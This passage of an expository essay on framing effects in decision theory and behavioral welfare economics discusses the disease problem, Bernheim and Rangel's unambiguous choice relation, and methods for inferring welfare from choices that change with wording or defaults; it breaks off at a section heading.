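The disease problem is harder to explain in this way. Sher and McKenzie showed people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. A speaker's wording for the certain programme therefore reveals something about their preference. But the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms, whereas participants in this experiment tended to describe the gamble partly in terms of lives saved and partly in terms of deaths. The explanation therefore requires that using "saved" for both options conveys a reason to prefer the certain one, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this.

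The psychologist David Mandel proposed in 2014 that the two wordings differ in meaning. People often use a number as a minimum, as when someone with four chairs says yes to "Do you have three chairs?" If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the certain programme might save more than 200, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it might save fewer than 200. It would then be sensible to prefer the certain programme only under the first wording. In one of Mandel's experiments, people who took the number as a minimum showed the framing effect and people who took it as exact did not.

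Mandel also added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 26 percent in the "die" version. With "exactly", 59 and 43 percent did, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. With about 38 people in each condition, this reduction was not statistically significant. *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson on the blog Data Colada, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In two years of classes, with 250 students in all, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people and 25 percent chose to let exactly 400 die.

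The "at least" reading may therefore explain some people's answers, but it doesn't explain the effect as a whole. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar reversals occur with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a sure gain as a minimum. They also mention a 1995 experiment by Anton Kühberger in which the effect vanished when the certain programme's description included both the people who would be saved and those who would not. This removes any doubt about the number, but it also shows everyone both wordings, so we can't tell which of the two changes made the effect vanish.

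### Valuing one outcome in two ways

Suppose that two descriptions are equivalent in meaning and convey the same information. It still doesn't follow that someone who responds to them differently has chosen badly. Standard theory assumes that people can always rank two options or else are exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues think this is asking too much. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no precise figure in mind. If they buy it for $14 under one description and refuse it at that price under another, neither decision goes against anything they care about. (A run of such decisions can still add up to something clearly worse, as Tversky and Kahneman's pair of bets did.)

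The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a bolder claim. He thinks that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing perfectly well that they describe the same thing. His leading example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis if his fleet is to sail. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Writing o for Iphigenia's death, F₁ and F₂ for the two ways of describing it, and A for abandoning the expedition, his preferences are:

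F₁(o) ≻ A and A ≻ F₂(o)

If preferences are about outcomes themselves, Agamemnon prefers o to A and A to o, which is incoherent. Bermúdez replies that preferences are always about outcomes under some description. A complicated situation can involve several values, and each description brings out some of them. A person who sees only one side of the situation understands less than Agamemnon. Unlike the students who saw only one version of the disease problem, Agamemnon has both descriptions in view, so telling him they are equivalent would not help.

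*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Bermúdez's argument in 2022 with critical commentaries. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, points out that Bermúdez's characters know the two descriptions refer to the same outcome and can think about it neutrally, so it is hard to see why their preferences should apply only to the outcome as described. Zultan (2022) argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and abhors another, and has to weigh them against each other, as people do with any option that has both advantages and drawbacks.

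These objections seem right about what Agamemnon prefers. Each of his two preferences sounds natural if one adds "other things being equal", and they then no longer conflict. But he also has to decide whether to sail, and the two preferences together don't help him do that. Nor do the objections show that he has a settled overall ranking. If he can't decide how much obedience matters against his daughter's life, his choice may depend on which description he is thinking about most, and this would be a problem for anyone trying to learn what he endorses. Even Zultan accepts that a frame can change how people perceive a particular aspect of an outcome, and that such effects don't always break down into separate trade-offs.

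### Which differences count

Invariance can constrain preferences only if there is some limit on what makes outcomes different. Bermúdez's framed outcomes suggest that one could keep preferences consistent by including the description in the outcome, so that "200 saved" and "400 dead" become different outcomes. But if every change in wording produced a different choice, nobody could ever violate invariance.

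In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains to do it, though not if he has turned down Rome. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home is a different outcome in each case, and Maurice's preferences are not circular. If it isn't, the outcomes are the same and his preferences are inconsistent.

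Broome's rule also applies to Allais's puzzle. Someone who wins nothing after refusing a certain $500,000 may feel worse than someone who wins nothing after choosing between two long shots. Under the rule, the usual choices break the independence axiom unless that feeling justifies a preference. So nobody can use the rule to test a person's choices for consistency without first judging which reasons are good.

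Economists would rather not decide for other people whether two descriptions present the same choice. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call frames "ancillary conditions", a category that includes when the choice is made. To separate these conditions from real characteristics of the options, they suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to a planner who wants to be guided by what the person would have chosen.

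Suppose the planner has to give someone either a red car or a green one. A red car is just as red when somebody else picks it, so colour belongs to the person's experience of the car, and the planner can sensibly ask which colour they would choose. The conditions under which a person chooses do not carry over in this way when the planner chooses for them. Suppose someone picks cake over fruit when the dessert trolley arrives but fruit over cake when ordering the day before. (Bernheim and Rangel give the example abstractly, with options x and y and times t and t − 1.) Describing the options as "cake that I choose at dinner" and "cake that I choose the day before" would remove the inconsistency, but the person's choices would then give the planner no guidance, because the planner can offer only cake that the planner chooses. To learn anything from those choices, the planner has to treat the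 options as plain cake and plain fruit, with the time of choosing as an ancillary condition.

Bernheim and Rangel then accept that the two choices conflict. Some people would trust the choice made the day before, because temptation played no part in it, while others would trust the choice made at dinner, because only then does the person fully appreciate the cake. Patterns of choice can't settle this dispute, so by default Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices as evidence and leave the ambiguity unresolved.

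The delegation test gives sensible results for the disease problem. The wording reaches only the official who chooses between the programmes, and each programme has the same effect on the 600 people whichever words the official read. The test is less clear for the card surcharge. If the word "surcharge" appears only on a sign that customers read while deciding how to pay, it is a condition of choosing. If it is also printed on the receipt and annoys them for the rest of the day, it is more like the colour of the car.

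Maurice would disagree with the test's result in his own case. If a planner sends him home, he hasn't been a coward, so cowardice depends on who chooses, and the planner must leave it out of the description. Likewise, Agamemnon would not have murdered anyone if somebody else had made the decision. Yet both men think that what they would be doing by choosing is what matters. The test suits a planner who has cars or pensions to hand out, but it works less well when choosing also affects what kind of person one becomes.

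### How far "mere frame" is a value judgment

A formal definition shows where the judgment enters. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, write ⪰* for a person's normative preference, a ranking that determines what the person should choose, as opposed to what they do choose. Let x and x′ be options, and let θ and θ′ be two values of some feature of the situation, such as two wordings. The feature is a frame only if, for all such options and values,

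(x, θ) ⪰* (x′, θ) implies (x, θ′) ⪰* (x′, θ′)

If a person should choose x over x′ under one wording, they should do so under every other, even if the wording changes what they actually choose. Naik and Reck note that Bernheim and Rangel resist the assumption that people have a normative preference, yet informally rely on this condition. Naik and Reck find it difficult to say what it means for a feature to affect choices but not well-being without some notion of what is better for the person.

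Economists therefore can't use the definition to identify frames from behaviour. Two economists might have a complete record of what someone chooses under every wording, default and time of day, and still disagree about which of these features are frames, because the definition concerns what the person should choose, which the record doesn't show. Naik and Reck discuss a case in which it is ambiguous whether a feature is a frame, and equally ambiguous what the options are. Bernheim and Rangel likewise expect analysts to differ over which features count as frames. Their method works whichever features an analyst chooses, and they consider it an advantage that analysts can use the method to see when a disagreement about welfare is really a disagreement about what counts as a frame.

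Much of the work of deciding whether two descriptions present the same choice requires no value judgment. Arithmetic shows that if exactly 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, and experiments can show whether speakers who quote survival rates tend to have good treatments in mind. A value judgment is needed only after these points are settled, when one asks whether the remaining difference gives anyone a reason to choose differently. Often the answer is obvious. For example, Bernheim and Rangel mention that an arbitrary number someone happens to see before choosing can influence the choice, and it would defy common sense to treat that number as part of what the person gets.

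People can judge that two descriptions present the same choice without having a view about which option is better. Someone can be sure that the words "saved" and "die" have no bearing on the choice between the two disease programmes and still have no idea which programme to adopt. This is why people with very different values can agree that the disease problem involves a frame. They are much less likely to agree about the receipt that causes annoyance, the dessert someone orders a day early, or the cowardice of staying at home, because in those cases they have to decide whether a feeling or a motive should count.

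Kahneman's proposal to let people decide for themselves which features are irrelevant avoids imposing an outsider's values, but it creates a difficulty for theories that try to define what someone endorses as the verdict that stays the same when only frames change. If frames are whatever the person considers irrelevant on reflection, a theorist has to know some of the person's reflective judgments before defining any of them. The theorist can start with features the person dismisses however the question is asked, such as the arbitrary number. For other features, the person's view of what is irrelevant may itself depend on how the question is asked.

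## What follows from conflicting choices if no frame is privileged?

Suppose everyone agrees that the wording of the disease problem is a mere frame. Someone takes the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, and nobody can say which wording deserves more trust. Their choices may still agree about other options. If they would turn down a third programme under both wordings, an official who wants to respect their choices has no reason to adopt it. Bernheim and Rangel built a general rule on this idea, under which we can conclude what is better for a person only where that person's choices agree.

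### Summarising choices made under different frames

Economists normally describe a choice by its menu, the set A of options available to the person. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) add a frame f, such as the order of the options, the default, or the time the person has to decide. They call the pair (A, f) an extended choice problem and write c(A, f) for the option the person chooses from menu A under frame f.

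An observer may know that someone's choices depend on the frame but be unable to see which frame was present each time. For each menu, the observer learns only which options the person chooses under at least one frame. Salant and Rubinstein ask when a single ranking could account for these choices. On every menu, the options the person sometimes chooses would have to be exactly those that no other option on the menu outranks.

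Such a ranking exists if the person meets two conditions. Each frame must bring to mind one way of ordering the options, and the person must then take the best option by that ordering. Also, if they take x from menu A under some frame and x from menu B under some frame, there must be a frame under which they take x from the two menus combined. The resulting ranking is transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. (A stronger version of the second condition guarantees a complete ranking, with ties.)

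Some simple patterns of choice fail the second condition. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who prefers x to y and y to z, and who picks the best available option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. Offered all three, this person picks x or z but never y, so a ranking that explained their choices would have to place x or z above y. But they sometimes pick y when offered only x and y, and also when offered only y and z, so neither x nor z can rank above y.

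Even a ranking that fits someone's choices perfectly may not be their preference. Suppose a person looks at only the first few options they notice, then picks the one they like best. The frame is the number of options they look at. The ranking that accounts for their choices places one option above another only if the person likes it more and also notices it sooner. Liking and noticing play the same part in this ranking, so nobody could tell from the ranking alone which factor was liking and which was noticing.

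### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel use a similar set-up with different letters. A choice situation is a pair (X, d), where X is the menu and d is the frame. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, which can contain more than one option if the person would be happy with either. An analyst decides which situations to admit as evidence about welfare. Bernheim and Rangel then define the unambiguous choice relation P*:

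x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admitted (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

The relation x P* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available. It is false if they choose y from a larger menu containing x under even one admitted frame, even if they always reject y when x and y are the only options. When the frame makes no difference and choices satisfy the usual axioms, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

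The definition of P* refers only to a person's choices, not to anything in their head. Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". They can therefore apply P* to someone who has no stable preference behind their choices. Salant and Rubinstein are more reluctant to use choices this way because they regard the link between what people choose and what is good for them as a strong assumption. They developed their framework mainly to describe behaviour.

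Under P*, an option can count as possibly best even if the person never takes it from the menu in question. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever the shop offers strawberry and one other flavour, but takes nothing when it offers thirty. P* rules out neither choice as best for this shopper. Taking nothing might be best, since that is what they do when faced with thirty jams, but strawberry might also be best, since they choose it over every other flavour, and over nothing, when the decision is easier.

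### Why P* never runs in a circle

A relation that put x above y, y above z and z above x would be useless for giving advice, because every option would have a better one. P* never does this, whatever choices the person makes. If it did, a person offered x, y and z together could not choose y, because x is available and x P* y. Nor could they choose z, since y is available, or x, since z is, so they would choose nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something in every admitted situation, with walking away counted as an option where it is possible. This rules out the cycle, and the same argument works for a cycle of any finite length.

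The argument needs the combined menu to be among the admitted situations, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite set of options appears as a menu under at least one admitted frame. They illustrate the problem that arises without this assumption with a person who takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. If these three menus are the only evidence, P* is cyclic. If the person also takes a when all three options are available, c P* a no longer holds, because they sometimes take a when c is present. This removes the cycle, leaving a P* b and b P* c, but P* does not rank a against c. P* therefore need not be transitive, but every finite menu contains at least one option that has no other option ranked above it.

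Real data rarely cover every menu. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, even if the frame never varies. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) computed P* from ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households and found that it contained a circle for about 19 percent of them. An analyst can use a model to predict what people would choose from the missing menus, but then the advice depends on the model as well as on the choices.

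### The most one can say without overruling a choice

Acyclicity alone doesn't single out P*, because a relation that ranked nothing above anything else would also be acyclic. Bernheim and Rangel's further argument for P* starts from the principle that a criterion based on choice should never overrule a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if the person chooses y in some admitted situation and the criterion ranks another option available there above y.

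P* never overrules a choice, because x P* y requires that the person never take y when x is available. Suppose another criterion ranks x above y although x P* y is false. Then there is some admitted situation in which the person takes y when x is available, and the criterion overrules that choice. Any criterion that never overrules a choice can therefore make only comparisons that P* also makes. Bernheim and Rangel call P* the most discerning criterion with this property.

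This result explains why P* is the natural rule for someone who refuses to favor any frame. Anyone who goes further than P* has to tell the person that at least one of the choices the analyst included was wrong. But P* can easily contradict what the person chose in situations the analyst left out.

### Unanimity across frames

P* becomes easier to apply when people are consistent within each frame. Suppose that under each frame d the person always takes the option with the highest utility, u_d, and that every menu can come up under every frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in this case

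x P* y if and only if u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every admitted d

If x has higher utility than y under every frame, the person never chooses y when x is on the menu. Conversely, if x P* y, the person turns down y under every frame when offered only x and y, so x must have higher utility than y under every frame.

Economists call this rule the Pareto criterion when they apply it to a group, where one outcome is better than another if it is better for every member. Some economists had already treated a person who chooses inconsistently as a group of selves, one for each frame. Bernheim and Rangel reach the conclusions on which all those selves would agree, without assuming that a person has multiple selves.

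The condition that every menu can come up under every frame can fail. If the frame is a default that the person may always keep, the default has to be on the menu, so nobody can offer them a choice between two other things alone. If the frame is the date of the decision, people can't choose at sixty how much to spend at thirty. In such cases P* is still well defined, but it may not coincide with unanimity. Wording and order usually satisfy the condition, because an experimenter can present any menu in any of the available wordings or orders.

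To illustrate unanimity, let x be the disease programme that saves 200 people for certain, y the gamble, and z a third programme that saves 100 people for certain. Suppose someone ranks x over y over z under the "saved" wording (frame 1), and y over x over z under the "die" wording (frame 2). They rank z last both times, so x P* z and y P* z. Their rankings of x and y conflict, so P* does not rank those two. An official who followed P* would reject z and could adopt either x or y.

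Suppose the same person now reads a leaflet, which serves as a third frame. It opens with the 400 deaths expected under x and tells the story of a child whom z would save. After reading it, they rank z over y over x. Because they prefer z to both x and y under this frame, P* loses both of its earlier comparisons. The conflict over x and y remains, so P* contains no comparisons at all, not even that saving 200 people for certain is better than saving 100.

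| Admitted frames | Comparisons in P* | Options left from x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | x over y, x over z, y over z | x |
| 1 and 2 | x over z, y over z | x and y |
| 2 and 3 | y over x | y and z |
| 1 and 3 | None | x, y and z |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None | x, y and z |

Frames 1 and 3 produce opposite rankings, like the good and bad moods in Salant and Rubinstein's example. Under these two frames the person never chooses y from the full menu, but P* doesn't rule y out, because the person chooses y when the only other option is z under frame 1 or x under frame 3.

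### Who decides which frames to admit

Admitting another frame can remove comparisons from P* but never add one, because x P* y requires a condition to hold in every admitted situation. The number of frames that agree doesn't matter. If someone ranks z last under ninety-nine frames and first under the hundredth, nothing is better than z under P*.

P* treats the frames on the list equally, but someone has to choose which frames to list, and that choice can determine the outcome. In the example, admitting only frame 1 leaves x as the only programme, while admitting only frames 2 and 3 rules out x and no other programme. Two analysts could therefore both apply P* correctly and give opposite advice about x.

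If the list of frames is broad enough, P* doesn't rank any options. Salant and Rubinstein describe a consumer who scores each option by multiplying its appeal by the number of advertisements for it, then chooses the option with the highest score. Enough advertising can make any option win. So if the list includes every possible amount of advertising, the consumer chooses each option on every menu under some frame, and P* is empty. Yet this consumer has definite tastes, which anyone could discover by advertising every option equally.

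Bernheim and Rangel accept the point, writing that inconsistencies across all conceivable situations might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide", and that an analyst would then have to leave out some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Most readers would want to remove the leaflet from the list for this reason, but it contains only true statements, and P* itself provides no grounds for removing it. If a theory of reflective endorsement admitted every presentation a skilled persuader could devise, it would probably be in the same position as the theory of the advertised consumer.

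### How much ambiguity is left

Even with a sensible list, P* may rank too few pairs to be useful. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that unanimity typically leaves many pairs unranked, and more of them as the data grow. Normally, we learn more about what a person wants by seeing more of their choices, but each new observation can only shrink P*.

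The problem gets worse when a policy affects many people. Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, considers people who would pay only a little for cleaner air but would demand a lot to give up the clean air they have. Suppose someone would pay at most $5 for one more unit and accept no less than $15 for losing one. At a price of $10, they keep whatever they started with, so we can't tell from their choices whether the unit or the money is better for them. In a society of such people, it is hard to find a change that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no such change exists. Mandler shows that, when conflicts of this kind are widespread enough, almost every optimal outcome is surrounded only by other optimal outcomes. If a factory then begins to pollute slightly, the old outcome typically remains optimal, and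 the criterion gives the government no reason to respond. Taxing a small amount of pollution is a textbook example of good policy, so a criterion that can't recommend it is much less useful.

One of Bernheim and Rangel's two replies is that the ambiguity is real and a criterion based on choice should leave it unresolved, which is the position they took on the cake and the fruit.

Their other reply is mathematical. As the inconsistencies in someone's choices become small, P* approaches the standard criterion. They illustrate this with a model in which an arbitrary number that a person has just seen changes how much they value one of two goods. To put figures on it, suppose someone with $20 spends w dollars on wine, and that the value they attach to the result is

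(20 − w) + 2d√w

where d depends on the arbitrary number. They get the highest value by spending d² dollars. If d can be anything from 2 to 3, they spend between $4 and $9. P* then rules out any amount outside that range, because moving to the nearest end of the range is better whatever d is, and it doesn't rank the amounts inside the range. If d varies only between 2.4 and 2.6, the range narrows to between $5.76 and $6.76. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this result. When a person's choices under every admitted frame come closer and closer to maximising a single utility function, the comparisons in P* converge on those of that function.

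The wine example also shows that Mandler's objection and this reply are compatible. P* rules out spending $12, but it doesn't rank $6.50 against $6.00, even if the right amount is obviously near those two. When inconsistencies are small, the range of unranked options is also small, but a small policy change can fall entirely within it.

The convergence result has limits that matter for reflective endorsement. It requires choices to be nearly consistent under every admitted frame, so one bizarre frame is enough to defeat it. It also requires options that are close to one another, such as slightly different amounts of wine. A choice between adopting and rejecting a programme has no intermediate options, so if an admitted frame changes the verdict, P* ranks neither option above the other.

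P* ranked options more often in Bouacida and Martin's data than the critics might have expected. Besides the grocery purchases, they analysed the choices of 102 students, who had picked between payment plans from every possible menu. Fifty-three percent of the students and all of the households made choices that no single ranking could explain. Among these inconsistent people, P* narrowed each menu to an average of 1.32 options for the students and 1.31 for the households. A low number is easier to reach with short menus like the students', but the grocery menus were longer. Bouacida and Martin got these figures without excluding any choices from their data. However, ordinary shopping is not designed to make people contradict themselves, and P* would have ranked fewer options if the data had come from experimenters who had searched for the wordings most likely to reverse a choice.

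Two options that P* doesn't rank may still differ in how good they are for the person. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of someone who goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough. Depending on the order of the list, this person might take any of the acceptable options, so their choices look like those of someone who is indifferent between them. But they may value some of the acceptable options far more than others. A planner who could rearrange the list would help them by moving the better options to the top, but couldn't learn from P* which ones those are.

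Unanimity can also be misleading when it does give an answer. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who ranks four options on two occasions, once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. Both times b comes above a, so unanimity favours b. Now suppose an observer's theory is that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking, they also reverse everything in between. Only two true rankings then fit both reports: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both place a above b. In either case, one report mistakenly swaps the two middle options and the other reverses the whole ranking.

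The theory of mistakes in this example is contrived, and few people reverse their rankings. But the example shows that agreement across frames is good evidence of what a person really prefers only if the frames don't all bias choices in the same direction. An analyst with a well-supported theory of how people make mistakes may learn more about their preferences than P* shows. For instance, the 2025 paper *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* shows that, for one form of limited rationality, price changes can reveal which of two options is better for a consumer. Bernheim and Rangel can answer that P* was never meant to recover a hidden ranking, and that anyone who overrules a choice the person makes under every admitted frame needs strong evidence that it was a mistake.

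## Can one frame, or a preference behind the frames, be singled out?

P* does not rank two options when the admitted frames lead to conflicting choices between them. To rank them, an analyst has to treat some of those choices as better evidence than others, which is easiest to justify when the person misunderstood what they were choosing.

### Discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding

American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they enjoy danger. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude choices like this from the analysis, a step economists call a refinement. But it is hard to say what makes such a choice a mistake. If a mistake is a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, and we learn their true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes, the definition is circular.

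*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) avoids the circle by setting two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have misunderstood the options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with information they already had, and they must choose differently from the same options when they understand them. An analyst can check both conditions without knowing what the person prefers, for example by asking factual questions.

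Bernheim imagines an investor called Norman. One asset starts at $10 and grows by 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days. Another pays $24 on the fifteenth day. The two are worth the same to within a few cents, but suppose Norman would pay $12 for the first and $18 for the second. This conflict doesn't show which price is wrong, or even that either is. If Norman also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has a reason to discard the $12 and keep the $18.

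The same approach can justify changing a frame without the analyst deciding what is good for people. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norman knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent of his income, though they would teach him nothing. If he worked through the decision with an adviser who explained the consequences but recommended nothing, he would then save 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over zero if those were the only options. Bernheim counts only the choices Norman makes after the advice, so he judges the advertisements better than doing nothing.

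Conflicting choices often survive this test, however. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported in 2009 that people buy less when shops display prices with tax included than when the till adds the tax. They assumed that shoppers choose correctly when the tax is on display. Bernheim thinks they needed more evidence, because their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the taxes. Shoppers may have forgotten about the tax while choosing, which would count as a misunderstanding. But the displayed tax may instead have made them think about giving money to the government, and so weigh the purchase differently.

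The leaflet that led someone to rank saving 100 people above saving 200 is another difficult case. If the leaflet confused them about the numbers, Bernheim's test excludes their choice. If they can state both numbers correctly and still choose the programme that saves 100, the test gives no grounds for excluding that choice, however manipulative the leaflet may seem.

People who pass a comprehension test may still not use that understanding when they choose. Bernheim describes an experiment with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi in which lessons on compound interest improved people's knowledge and raised what they would pay for investments like Norman's first asset. But their decisions did not improve overall, because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson rather than the explanation and raised their valuations indiscriminately.

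When people understand every frame, refinement removes none of them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and could sell it back, and their median was $7.12. All of them knew what a mug was, and students in both groups could leave with either a mug or money. It seems irrational to value a mug twice as highly because one already has it, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If one person gave both valuations, Bernheim would conclude only that the mug is worth something between the two.

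### Learning from people whose choices don't vary

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from people who would choose the same option under either of two frames. They call these people consistent and take their choices at face value. The difficulty is finding out what they prefer when each person has chosen only once, under one frame. Goldin and Reck solve it with four assumptions:

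- The frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames really does prefer it.
- The frame influences people in only one direction.

Let Y(0) be the share of people who choose an option under the frame less favourable to it, and Y(1) the share who choose it under the more favourable frame. Then, among consistent people, the share who prefer the option is

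Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

Suppose an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 percent agree, and if they are included unless they opt out, 65 percent stay in. The 40 percent who opted in went against the default, and by the fourth assumption they would also have agreed when agreeing was the default. Likewise, the 35 percent who opted out would have refused under either rule. So 75 percent of customers are consistent, and about 53 percent of these (40/75) prefer to share their data. The remaining 25 percent follow the default.

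The formula doesn't show what that last group prefers. All of them might want to share their data, or none might, so the proportion of all customers who want to share could still be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent, the range the company started with.

Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. The share who joined rose from 49.1 percent before the change to 85.9 percent after it. By the formula, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of these preferred to join. To say anything about the other 36.8 percent, they had to add assumptions about how those employees compare with the consistent ones.

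| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| They prefer joining as often as consistent employees do | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They match consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

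The data count against the simplest of these assumptions, that the two groups have the same preferences. Groups of employees with more consistent members also had more members who preferred to join. The other two assumptions imply that most people who follow the default would rather join. Their estimates differ by almost 15 points, though, and the choices alone can't show which is more accurate.

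Better evidence would come from something, such as a simpler form, that makes people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose that with the simpler form, 45 percent of the internet company's customers agree under opt-in and 50 percent under opt-out. The share who are consistent rises by 20 points, to 95 percent, but the share who consistently agree rises by only 5 points, to 45 percent. This means that a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along. People swayed by a frame may therefore want something quite different from everyone else.

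The same arithmetic, applied to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, implies that half of the students are consistent. These are the 22 percent who chose the certain programme even under the "die" wording and the 28 percent who gambled even under the "saved" wording, so 44 percent of the consistent students prefer the certain programme. The other half would answer according to the wording. The fourth assumption is doubtful here, since about a quarter of the Princeton students who gave different answers to the two versions switched in the unexpected direction. Goldin and Reck show that such people move the formula's result towards 50 percent, so the true figure would be below 44 percent if the other assumptions hold.

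The third assumption can also fail, because a person can make the same mistake under both frames. Young, low-paid employees who declined the pension under either default may have been short-sighted. But the groups least keen to join were also the most likely to leave the company within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck found this somewhat reassuring, because declining may have been a sensible choice for those groups.

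Even when all its assumptions hold, the method estimates shares of a population. If an individual's answer depends on the wording, the method can't show which answer to keep, unless that person resembles the people whose answers are stable. Some psychologists would say that people whose answers depend on the wording have no preference that matters. If these psychologists are right, only the consistent people have preferences to measure, and the lower rows of the pension table estimate something that doesn't exist.

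### Weighing frames when nobody knows which is right

Naik and Reck assume that everyone does have such a preference. On their account, one frame is the normative frame, in which a person's choices reveal what they should choose, but the planner who has to decide for them doesn't know which frame it is. The planner can then treat the decision like any other choice under uncertainty. Let u(x, θ) be the value of option x according to the person's choices under frame θ, and let ψ(θ) be the weight the planner gives to that frame, with the weights adding up to 1. The overall value of x is

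w(x) = Σ ψ(θ) · u(x, θ)

Suppose x is worth 10 under one frame and 2 under another, while y is worth 7 under the first and 6 under the second. Then P* can't rank them.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Equal weights | Weight of 0.6 on frame 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6.8 | 2 |
| y | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6 |

Equal weights favor y, but x wins if the planner gives frame 1 a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. A planner who has no idea what the weights should be can use maximin, which compares the options' worst cases and favors y. Naik and Reck also allow for planners who can narrow the weight down to a range. Such a planner judges each option at the weight in the range least favorable to it. If the weight on frame 1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, this rule favors y (6.5 against 6). If it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the rule favors x (6.8 against 6.6).

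Unlike P*, these rules always produce an answer, but the answer depends on comparing values across frames. The person's choices under frame 1 show only that they prefer x to y there, not that the difference is 3 points or that a point under frame 1 is worth as much as a point under frame 2. If we double the values under frame 1, to 20 and 14, the person still makes the same choices, but equal weights now favor x by 11 to 10. If we instead subtract 10 from both original values under frame 1, the choices again stay the same, but the worst case becomes 0 for x and −3 for y, so maximin now favors x.

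Economists face the same difficulty when they compare one person's gain with another's loss, and Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved it. One partial solution is to measure each option by the sum of money that would be equally good for the person. This works if there is a starting point at which the person's wellbeing and the value of extra money are the same under every frame. Naik and Reck find such a starting point in some models of behaviour but not in others.

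Sometimes a planner can avoid the problem by choosing a policy that does reasonably well whichever frame is right. Naik and Reck consider a pension default for someone who tends to stick with defaults. If sticking with them is just a bias, an extreme default can be attractive because it pushes people into making their own decision. But if changing the default is a real burden, an extreme default imposes that burden on them. A default equal to what the person would choose if opting out were no burden is safer because it does fairly well on either view.

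In the disease problem, no third programme offers such a compromise, so the result depends on the weights. Naik and Reck interpret these in two main ways. A weight can be the probability that a frame is the right one, which makes sense only if one of the frames is right. Or it can express the planner's philosophical judgment about how much each frame should count. The second interpretation doesn't require a fact about which frame is right, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the planner's values, not only on those of the person whose welfare is being judged. Naik and Reck defend the assumption that a normative frame exists by pointing out that it may be unknown, or even unknowable, and that assuming it helps to locate disagreements about welfare. That is a good reason to use the model, but it isn't evidence that people have the preference it assumes.

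### When no amount of choice data is enough

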